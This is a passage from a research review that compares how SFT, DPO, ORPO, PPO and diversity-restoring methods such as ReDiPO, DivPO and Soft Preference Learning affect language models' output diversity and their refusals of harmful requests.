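ORPO's loss includes the SFT loss on the preferred answers, so its results hint at what SFT on the same safety data might have achieved. The ORPO model gave harmful answers to 45.8% of the DataAdvisor prompts, far more than the DPO or PPO models. The researchers mention this result when they discuss the lack of safety data in their SFT stage. But ORPO also used a different learning rate and a different preference term, so a model trained by plain SFT on the safe answers would have been a much better control.

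In Janiak and colleagues' tests, DPO affected diversity as the claim predicts, but only weakly. Semantic diversity fell on all four harmless sets, by 6% on average, while lexical diversity rose on all four. They never tested the LLaMA base model, so their figures don't establish whether SFT had already removed more diversity than DPO did. In the *Olmo 3* Instruct route, DPO removed 37% of the diversity left after SFT.

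The methods with the best safety results did not lose the most diversity. PPO matched DPO's safety results on DataAdvisor while losing only about 1% of the SFT model's semantic diversity. KTO lost 15% and gave more harmful answers than either on both BeaverTails and DataAdvisor. This is some of the best evidence that safety gains and diversity losses can occur separately. However, the tables give single values without error margins, and PPO's small loss is an average that includes gains on two sets and a clear drop on summaries.

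The separate diversity measures are safer to use than the published overall score, which hides most of this. The paper describes that score as an average of three measures, but almost all the figures for the non-summary tasks match an average of only semantic and lexical diversity. On the familiar instructions, DPO's score therefore rose from 0.469 to 0.474 even though its answers became more alike in meaning. For summaries, the published scores equal one minus that average, which would reverse the ranking.

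Answer length also complicates the comparison. The judge rated the DPO and KTO models' answers as less concise than the SFT model's, and longer answers to the same question may have more content in common. Karouzos and colleagues checked length in *Olmo 3* and found that it did not explain their ranking of the models.

Experimenters partly control how far each method moves the model. Janiak and colleagues tuned PPO's KL penalty to keep the divergence from the starting model below 6, because false refusals rose steeply above that. A different limit could have changed PPO's results on both safety and diversity.

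### Comparisons of training objectives

A fairer test of the loss function would keep the data fixed. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to do this in *Objective Matters* with six training objectives, including SFT, DPO, ORPO and SFT with a KL penalty. They fine-tuned models on harmless tasks in mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity, then tested them with five kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. The models were already chat models before this fine-tuning, so the experiment measures how training erodes existing safety and doesn't show how a base model acquires it.

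With 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, the objectives gave similar results, and the choice of starting model mattered more. Differences became clear at 200,000 to 400,000 tokens. Successful attacks rose most steeply with SFT and DPO and were least frequent with ORPO. If the same holds elsewhere, the safety effect a study assigns to a training stage will depend on how many tokens the stage used.

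The averages are less clear than this pattern suggests. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on mathematics problems, attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time after SFT, 9.1% after DPO and 6.8% after ORPO, averaged over all amounts of training. The margins of error were 1.0 to 1.3 points, so SFT and DPO were indistinguishable. The highest rate, 11.5%, came from SFT with a KL penalty, which Vennemeyer and colleagues elsewhere count among the safer choices. On the other three tasks, the rates for all six objectives were between 10.8% and 12.4%, with overlapping margins of error.

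ORPO's advantage also came with slower learning. After 800,000 tokens, attacks on the ORPO model succeeded 8.7% of the time, and it solved 60.0% of the mathematics problems. Inoculation prompting adds explicit requests for bad behaviour to some training prompts so that the model links the behaviour to the request. With this method, attacks succeeded 9.3% of the time, and the model solved 73.5% of the problems. A method that changes a model less will often do less damage, so comparing the methods at equal accuracy would show whether ORPO protects safety or just learns the task more slowly.

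The data were not fully matched either. DPO and ORPO need a rejected answer for every prompt, and the researchers included unsafe answers among them. SFT did not use those answers. Despite this extra information about safety, DPO did no better than SFT, which fits the view that DPO alone is a weak way to protect refusals. But the printed DPO loss omits the reference model, and if the code also omitted it, the experiment tested a method other than DPO. The study compared task performance, vulnerability to attacks and personality traits, but not output diversity.

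Karouzos and colleagues studied the question by looking at diversity in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity under Domain Shift* (2026). Domain shift means that a model meets a different kind of text from the kind it trained on. According to their later paper on *Olmo 3*, the study showed that how developers adapt a model to the new domain matters more than the alignment objective. That agrees with the two rounds of SFT in *Olmo 3*, where the same loss function changed diversity in opposite directions when the data and starting points differed.

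### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing four versions of one base model, one with SFT only, one with DPO only, one with both and one with neither. They would make this comparison once with general data and once with safety examples added, measuring refusals and diversity in every model. The version with neither stage is the same in both cases, so the experiment needs seven models. Two more would show whether it matters which stage receives the safety examples. The next table shows where some earlier work fits in this nine-model design.

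| | No DPO | DPO on general data | DPO with safety data |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No SFT** | Any base model | – | – |
| **SFT on general data** | Janiak and colleagues' SFT model | – | Janiak and colleagues' DPO model |
| **SFT with safety data** | Menezes and colleagues' refusal model | The small OLMo-2 copies in *Similar Models Learn Differently* | Apertus-8B in *How I Aligned Your Model* |

These models can't replace the missing experiment because they come from different base models and datasets. The important gap is the first row, DPO-only models. Without them, a small effect from DPO could mean that the method is weak or only that it was applied after supervised fine-tuning.

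The details would matter as much as the layout:

- The answers in the SFT data should be the chosen answers in the preference pairs, so that both methods learn from the same good text. DPO would still see rejected answers that SFT does not, and this difference is part of the method.
- Every model, including the base model, should receive the same plain-text prompt, with a second test in the chat template.
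- Each model should give at least ten or so answers per prompt at the same temperature. Refusal can then be a rate for each prompt, and diversity can exclude the prompts that any model refuses.
- The researchers should repeat each run several times, because the same preference pairs can produce very different false refusal rates, as they did for Llama in the Arabic study.
- They should test several amounts of training and compare models with similar answer quality, so that a method that barely changes the model does not win by default.

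To illustrate the calculation, suppose the four models trained on one kind of data had the following harmlessness scores, where higher is better.

| | No DPO | DPO | Effect of DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No SFT** | 42 | 36 | −6 |
| **SFT** | 48 | 44 | −4 |
| **Effect of SFT** | +6 | +8 | |

SFT raises the score by 6 points without DPO and by 8 with DPO, an average of 7. DPO lowers the score by 6 points without SFT and by 4 with SFT, an average of 5. The 2-point difference between SFT's two effects is the interaction, which measures how much the effect of one method depends on the presence of the other.

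Stage attribution would use only three of the four scores. As the score goes from 42 to 48 to 44, SFT accounts for 6 points of a total gain of 2, or 300%, and DPO accounts for −200%. Such percentages are useless when the methods have opposite effects, whereas the average effects remain easy to read. The fourth score, which the checkpoints of an ordinary pipeline can't provide, shows that in this example DPO lowers harmlessness even without SFT before it, so DPO's poor result is not just a consequence of following SFT.

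The same calculation works for diversity. If DPO's average effect on diversity were clearly larger than SFT's with both kinds of data, that would be good evidence that the claim about preference tuning holds for the objective itself. If the effects changed size or sign with the data, it would make more sense to focus mainly on the data.

Differences as small as those in the example would be hard to measure. If the scores were percentages of independent test prompts, clearly distinguishing a 2-point interaction from chance would take about 10,000 prompts per model. Giving all four models the same prompts would reduce that number, but variation between training runs would remain.

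## Attempts to recover diversity while keeping safety

If a developer can restore a chat model's diversity without weakening its refusals, diversity and refusals are at least partly separable in that model. But the developer can't tell from a successful repair which training stage caused the loss, because DPO can bring back ideas that disappeared during SFT.

### Preference pairs that favour variety

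Samuel and colleagues call their method ReDiPO. It adds another round of ordinary DPO to a finished chat model, using pairs built as follows:

1. For each of 5,535 open questions, brainstorming requests and writing tasks, they sample 16 answers from the base model and 16 from the finished model.
2. The finished model rewrites each base answer in its own style, with instructions to keep the content.
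3. A judge model removes unsafe answers. A reward model then removes those that score below 85% of the finished model's average for the prompt. Prompts with too few remaining answers drop out.
4. Each remaining answer gets a distinctness score, which is 1 minus its similarity to the closest other answer.
5. Two answers can form a pair only if their reward scores are similar. The more distinct one becomes the chosen answer. For each prompt, training uses the quarter of the pairs with the largest gaps in distinctness.

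In a set of monsters with a dozen child ghosts and one moth, each ghost has a similarity of 0.9 to its closest neighbour and so scores 0.1. The moth's closest neighbour has a similarity of 0.5, so the moth scores 0.5. If the moth and a ghost are about equally good, DPO trains the model to prefer the moth. The ranking discards pairs of ghosts because there is almost no gap between them.

The quality filter removed 54% of the about 176,000 answers collected for the *Olmo 3* model, while the safety filter removed 2%. Rewriting mostly kept the base model's ideas. One of the researchers checked 30 rewrites per model and found that they kept the topic at least partly in 93% of cases for Olmo, 87% for Llama and 70% for Qwen, many of whose base answers had been empty or incoherent.

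The table gives the average number of different answers in ten samples on NoveltyBench, a set of 100 prompts with many possible answers. It also gives the share of direct harmful requests from HarmBench that received a harmful answer. The DPO column is a control that uses preference pairs chosen for quality alone. DivPO is an earlier method for increasing diversity.

| Model and measure | Base | Finished model | DPO | DivPO | ReDiPO |
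|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, different answers | 8.78 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 6.00 |
| Qwen3-4B, harmful (%) | 41.3 | 4.2 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| Olmo 3 7B, different answers | 8.17 | 5.57 | 5.17 | 5.23 | 7.43 |
| Olmo 3 7B, harmful (%) | 55.4 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 8.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, different answers | 8.79 | 5.16 | 3.67 | 4.97 | 7.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, harmful (%) | 52.5 | 22.5 | 36.7 | 25.0 | 19.2 |

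ReDiPO increased the number of different answers by 134% in Qwen, 33% in Olmo and 44% in Llama. It recovered 55%, 72% and 62%, respectively, of the variety lost between the base model and the finished model. DivPO changed the number of different answers by 0% in Qwen, −6% in Olmo and −4% in Llama.

In samples published by Samuel and colleagues, the finished Llama model named boxing eight times out of ten when asked for a combat sport, the DPO model ten times and the ReDiPO model four times. On the monster prompt, they count ten different creatures from ReDiPO and six from the finished Qwen model, though three of ReDiPO's ten backstories still concern a child called Elara.

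### Whether refusals survived

With ReDiPO, the harmful response rate fell slightly in all three models. Judging from the percentages, there were 240 test prompts, so Qwen gave three fewer harmful answers, Olmo five and Llama eight. In Llama, 15 answers changed from harmful to safe and 7 changed from safe to harmful, which could easily be due to chance. These results are decent evidence that ReDiPO did not make the models worse at refusing direct harmful requests, but they don't show that it improved safety.

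Samuel and colleagues measured variety at a temperature of 1.0 but tested safety using only the most likely answer to each harmful prompt. Like the *Olmo 3* safety study, they could therefore have missed refusals that had become less consistent. Training that spreads probability over more answers might have this side effect, and sampling each harmful prompt repeatedly would check for it. HarmBench's direct requests also don't cover jailbreaks.

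None of the five benchmarks measures over-refusal either. A model that became more likely to refuse any request would produce fewer harmful responses, just as a model with better judgement would. In one published example, the finished Qwen model wrote a persuasive article that presented the Syrian civil war as a purely internal struggle, while the ReDiPO model declined. Scores on IFEval, which tests checkable instructions, give some reassurance that the models did not start refusing ordinary requests. The pass rate barely changed in Qwen and rose by 2 points in Olmo, but it fell noticeably in Llama, from 74.3% to 68.4%.

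Safety also depended on the training prompts. In a separate comparison, Samuel and colleagues trained Qwen with ReDiPO on 5,500 story-writing prompts. This raised the number of different answers to 5.88, but the harmful response rate was 7.5%, compared with 4.2% in the finished model. They also trained a model on the same prompts with DDPO, Chung and colleagues' method, which gives a pair more weight when its chosen answer is unusual. The DDPO model gave 6.83 different answers and had a harmful response rate of 29.6%. It learned from human-written stories without ReDiPO's filters, and its general answer quality also fell steeply, so the lost refusals may be part of a broader decline.

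ReDiPO probably preserved refusals because its training prompts are mostly harmless and its filter removes unsafe answers, so no training pair should teach the model to prefer an unsafe answer to a refusal. But the published ablations (runs that each leave out one component) don't include one without the safety filter, so the filter's contribution is unknown.

### The same loss with different pairs

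Because ReDiPO uses the standard DPO loss, the loss alone cannot explain why preference tuning makes a model's outputs less diverse. In an ablation on Olmo, Samuel and colleagues selected preference pairs at random, and the model gave 5.76 different answers, close to the 5.57 it gave before training. Selecting pairs for distinctness raised the number to 7.43.

This does not rule out that ordinary preference data reduce a model's diversity, and the Llama control suggests that they can. DPO on pairs chosen for quality cut Llama's number of different answers from 5.16 to 3.67 and raised its harmful response rate from 22.5% to 36.7%. Forty answers changed from safe to harmful, far more than chance would explain. The same training barely changed diversity in Olmo and did not change it in Qwen, which had little to begin with. All three models had already been through full post-training, so these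 controls show the effect of a further round of DPO, not of the developers' original preference stage.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization* (DivPO), change how preference pairs are selected. They sample a pool of answers from the model and score them with a reward model. They then choose the most unusual answer from those near the top of the score range and reject the most common answer from those near the bottom. A threshold sets how far from the top or bottom an answer may be. They measure how unusual an answer is by its probability, by how often its words appear in the pool, or by asking another model.

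In their simplest experiment, Llama 3.1 8B had to invent a person with a first name, a birthplace and a job. The next table gives the number of different values as a share of all valid answers, averaged over the three attributes. Offline training uses a fixed set of answers, while online training keeps sampling new ones from the model. The DivPO row uses word frequency as its measure of diversity.

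| Training | Offline (%) | Online (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 17.4 | 17.1 |
| DPO | 20.4 | 8.5 |
| DivPO | 45.0 | 54.1 |

The model's variety score before training was 24.1%, which is probably too high, because only 45.5% of its answers were valid and a smaller set of answers tends to contain fewer repeats. Nearly all of the trained models' answers were valid, so their scores are comparable. SFT left slightly less variety than offline DPO but twice as much as online DPO, so these results don't support a general ranking of SFT and DPO. DivPO's reported gain of 45.6% over online DPO is in percentage points. The DivPO model produced more than six times as many different values as the online DPO model.

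The gain was smaller in fiction. Lanchantin and colleagues had models suggest five keywords for a story title, then had the original Llama model write stories from them. With a 30% threshold, the keywords were 74.6% more varied than after DPO, with 6.4% lower quality, but the stories contained only 15% more distinct words. The persona and story experiments did not include a safety test. The harmful response rates in the first table, which changed little, come from Samuel and colleagues' own version of DivPO.

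It is unclear why DivPO worked in the original experiments but failed in the later comparison. Samuel and colleagues argue that such methods can only promote answers that still appear among the samples. If a model writes about a ghost 97% of the time, all 16 samples will be about ghosts in 61% of cases. ReDiPO avoids this problem by including the base model's answers. Another possible explanation is that Lanchantin and colleagues trained and tested on the same narrow tasks, whereas Samuel and colleagues tested on unfamiliar prompts. The measure of distinctness may also matter. The later version of DivPO selected improbable text, which can be an odd description of the same ghost, while ReDiPO compares embeddings. An ablation that built ReDiPO's pairs from the finished model's answers alone would show how much the base model's answers contribute, but none has been published.

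### Changing the loss

Slocum and colleagues keep ordinary preference pairs and separate the two parts of the KL penalty, which their theory blames for the narrowing. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, maximises

E[ r(y) ] + a H(π) − b H(π, π₀)

Here H(π) is the model's entropy and H(π, π₀) is the cross-entropy, the average of −log π₀ over the model's own answers. When a equals b, this is the usual objective. When a is larger than b, the optimum is the usual DPO optimum raised to the power b/a and renormalised, so the ratio a/b acts as a temperature on whole answers.

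If typicality bias has squared the probabilities of the four monsters, Soft Preference Learning with a ratio of 2 takes the square root and, after normalisation, restores the original probabilities. Raising the ordinary sampling temperature instead flattens the probabilities for each token, so the small risk of a nonsensical word at each step adds up over a long answer. When Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO model for stories about a doctor, the doctor was usually called Amelia. At a temperature of 1.4, one story broke down into fragments of code. Soft Preference Learning with a ratio of 2 gave the doctors different names and kept the text mostly readable.

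They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH-RLHF, a collection of human judgements about helpful and harmless answers, and compared three measures of diversity with three of quality. Their method gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature in all nine combinations, and beat the other sampling methods in six. On hard school mathematics problems, it needed 84 attempts to match what a DPO model achieved with 128. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems.

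None of these measures isolates safety. One quality measure is a reward model trained on HH-RLHF, which would probably penalise some harmful answers, but an average reward can't show whether the language model still refuses harmful requests. The formula could weaken refusals because it flattens every distribution, including those where a developer wants no variety. If refusal and compliance each count as a single answer, a model that would refuse the scam request 99% of the time under DPO would refuse it 91% of the time with a ratio of 2 and 76% with a ratio of 4. A developer could avoid this by using the higher ratio only on harmless prompts, but Slocum and colleagues did not test that.

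Ko and colleagues give the best evidence that the loss matters when the data stay the same. They trained a small Qwen model with several losses on one collection of successful and failed actions in navigation, puzzles and online shopping. Their own loss, which sets target odds between successful actions, gave the highest success rates and the widest range of successful strategies, ahead of DPO and two adaptations of DivPO. This shows that a new loss can preserve variety without new pairs, and it complements ReDiPO's finding that new pairs can restore variety under the old loss. The three tasks contain no harmful requests, so the experiment did not test refusal.

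### A lighter SFT stage

Diversity can also be protected during SFT. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason about whether a request is safe. They first used deliberately light SFT, with a low learning rate and three passes through about 3,600 examples. These paired each of 1,000 harmful prompts with up to four different reasoning traces and answers from DeepSeek-R1. Not all of the answers had to be safe, because the aim was to teach the model a way of reasoning while keeping its responses varied.

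Kim and colleagues report that stopping supervised fine-tuning (SFT) early kept more variety in the model's samples and led to better safety with few unnecessary refusals after reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning rewarded safe answers to harmful prompts and helpful answers to harmless ones.

The reason may be their reinforcement learning method, GRPO, which samples eight answers to a prompt and learns from the differences in their rewards. If heavy SFT leaves a model refusing a harmless question that sounds alarming 99% of the time, all eight answers will be refusals 92% of the time, and the model will get almost no signal that answering would be better. At a refusal rate of 80%, this happens only 17% of the time. Variety after SFT can therefore help a model learn when not to refuse.

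Kim and colleagues also found that without harmless prompts in the reinforcement learning stage, the reward quickly stopped rising, the responses became short, and the model refused even harmless requests. Adding ordinary and ambiguous prompts prevented this.

These results support the view that too much SFT can reduce useful variety, and that less SFT doesn't necessarily make the finished model less safe. They don't show that the finished model gives varied answers, because variety here is used to find better behaviour during the next training stage. The light SFT was also applied to a model that had already been instruction-tuned.

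### Asking for variety

The easiest way to recover diversity is to change the prompt, which requires no retraining. Zhang and colleagues propose Verbalized Sampling, which prompts the model to give several answers at once with a probability for each. They report 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity in creative writing as with a direct request, without a loss of safety.

Much of that gain may come from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares Verbalized Sampling with a plain request for all possible answers to simple questions. The table gives the share of possible answers each model covered when it could list up to 50.

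| Prompt | Llama 8B (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request, user's message | 88.6 | 89.8 |
| Request with probabilities, user's message | 89.8 | 84.3 |
| Plain request, system prompt | 72.0 | 68.1 |
| Original Verbalized Sampling prompt, system prompt | 79.2 | 68.6 |

Asking for probabilities, as Verbalized Sampling does, helped Llama somewhat. It made little difference to GPT-4o when the instruction was in the system prompt and hurt it when the instruction was in the user's message. The placement of the instruction mattered more than whether it asked for probabilities. The main experiments omit Verbalized Sampling because it did no better than the plain request. However, the method is aimed largely at creative writing, so questions with a fixed set of answers are an unusual test of it, and the comparison does not cover safety.

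Karouzos and colleagues seem to contradict Zhang and colleagues because the two groups measure different things. Karouzos and colleagues argue that changes at inference cannot repair the loss because it lies in the weights. They removed the model's written reasoning and compared answers sampled separately, so no answer could depend on another. In a list, each answer can depend on the ones before it. A model that gives the ghost 97% of the time will produce almost nothing else in ten separate conversations, but it is unlikely to list the ghost four times when asked for four monsters in one reply. The weights can therefore contain the other monsters even when separate samples almost never show them.

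Samuel and colleagues tested the claim by Karouzos and colleagues more closely. They gave the finished models three system prompts that asked for unusual or original answers, and still sampled each answer separately. The average number of different answers rose from 2.56 to 3.75 in Qwen, from 5.57 to 6.34 in Olmo and from 5.16 to 5.21 in Llama. These gains closed 19%, 30% and 1% of the gap between each finished model and its base, compared with 55% to 72% for ReDiPO. So prompting can recover some of the lost diversity in separate samples, but in these models it recovered much less than retraining did.

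The use determines whether diversity matters more within one reply or across separate replies. A game designer who wants ten monsters can ask for ten in one reply, and that list may work well. But if a thousand designers each ask for one monster, most will still get the same one, a ghost.
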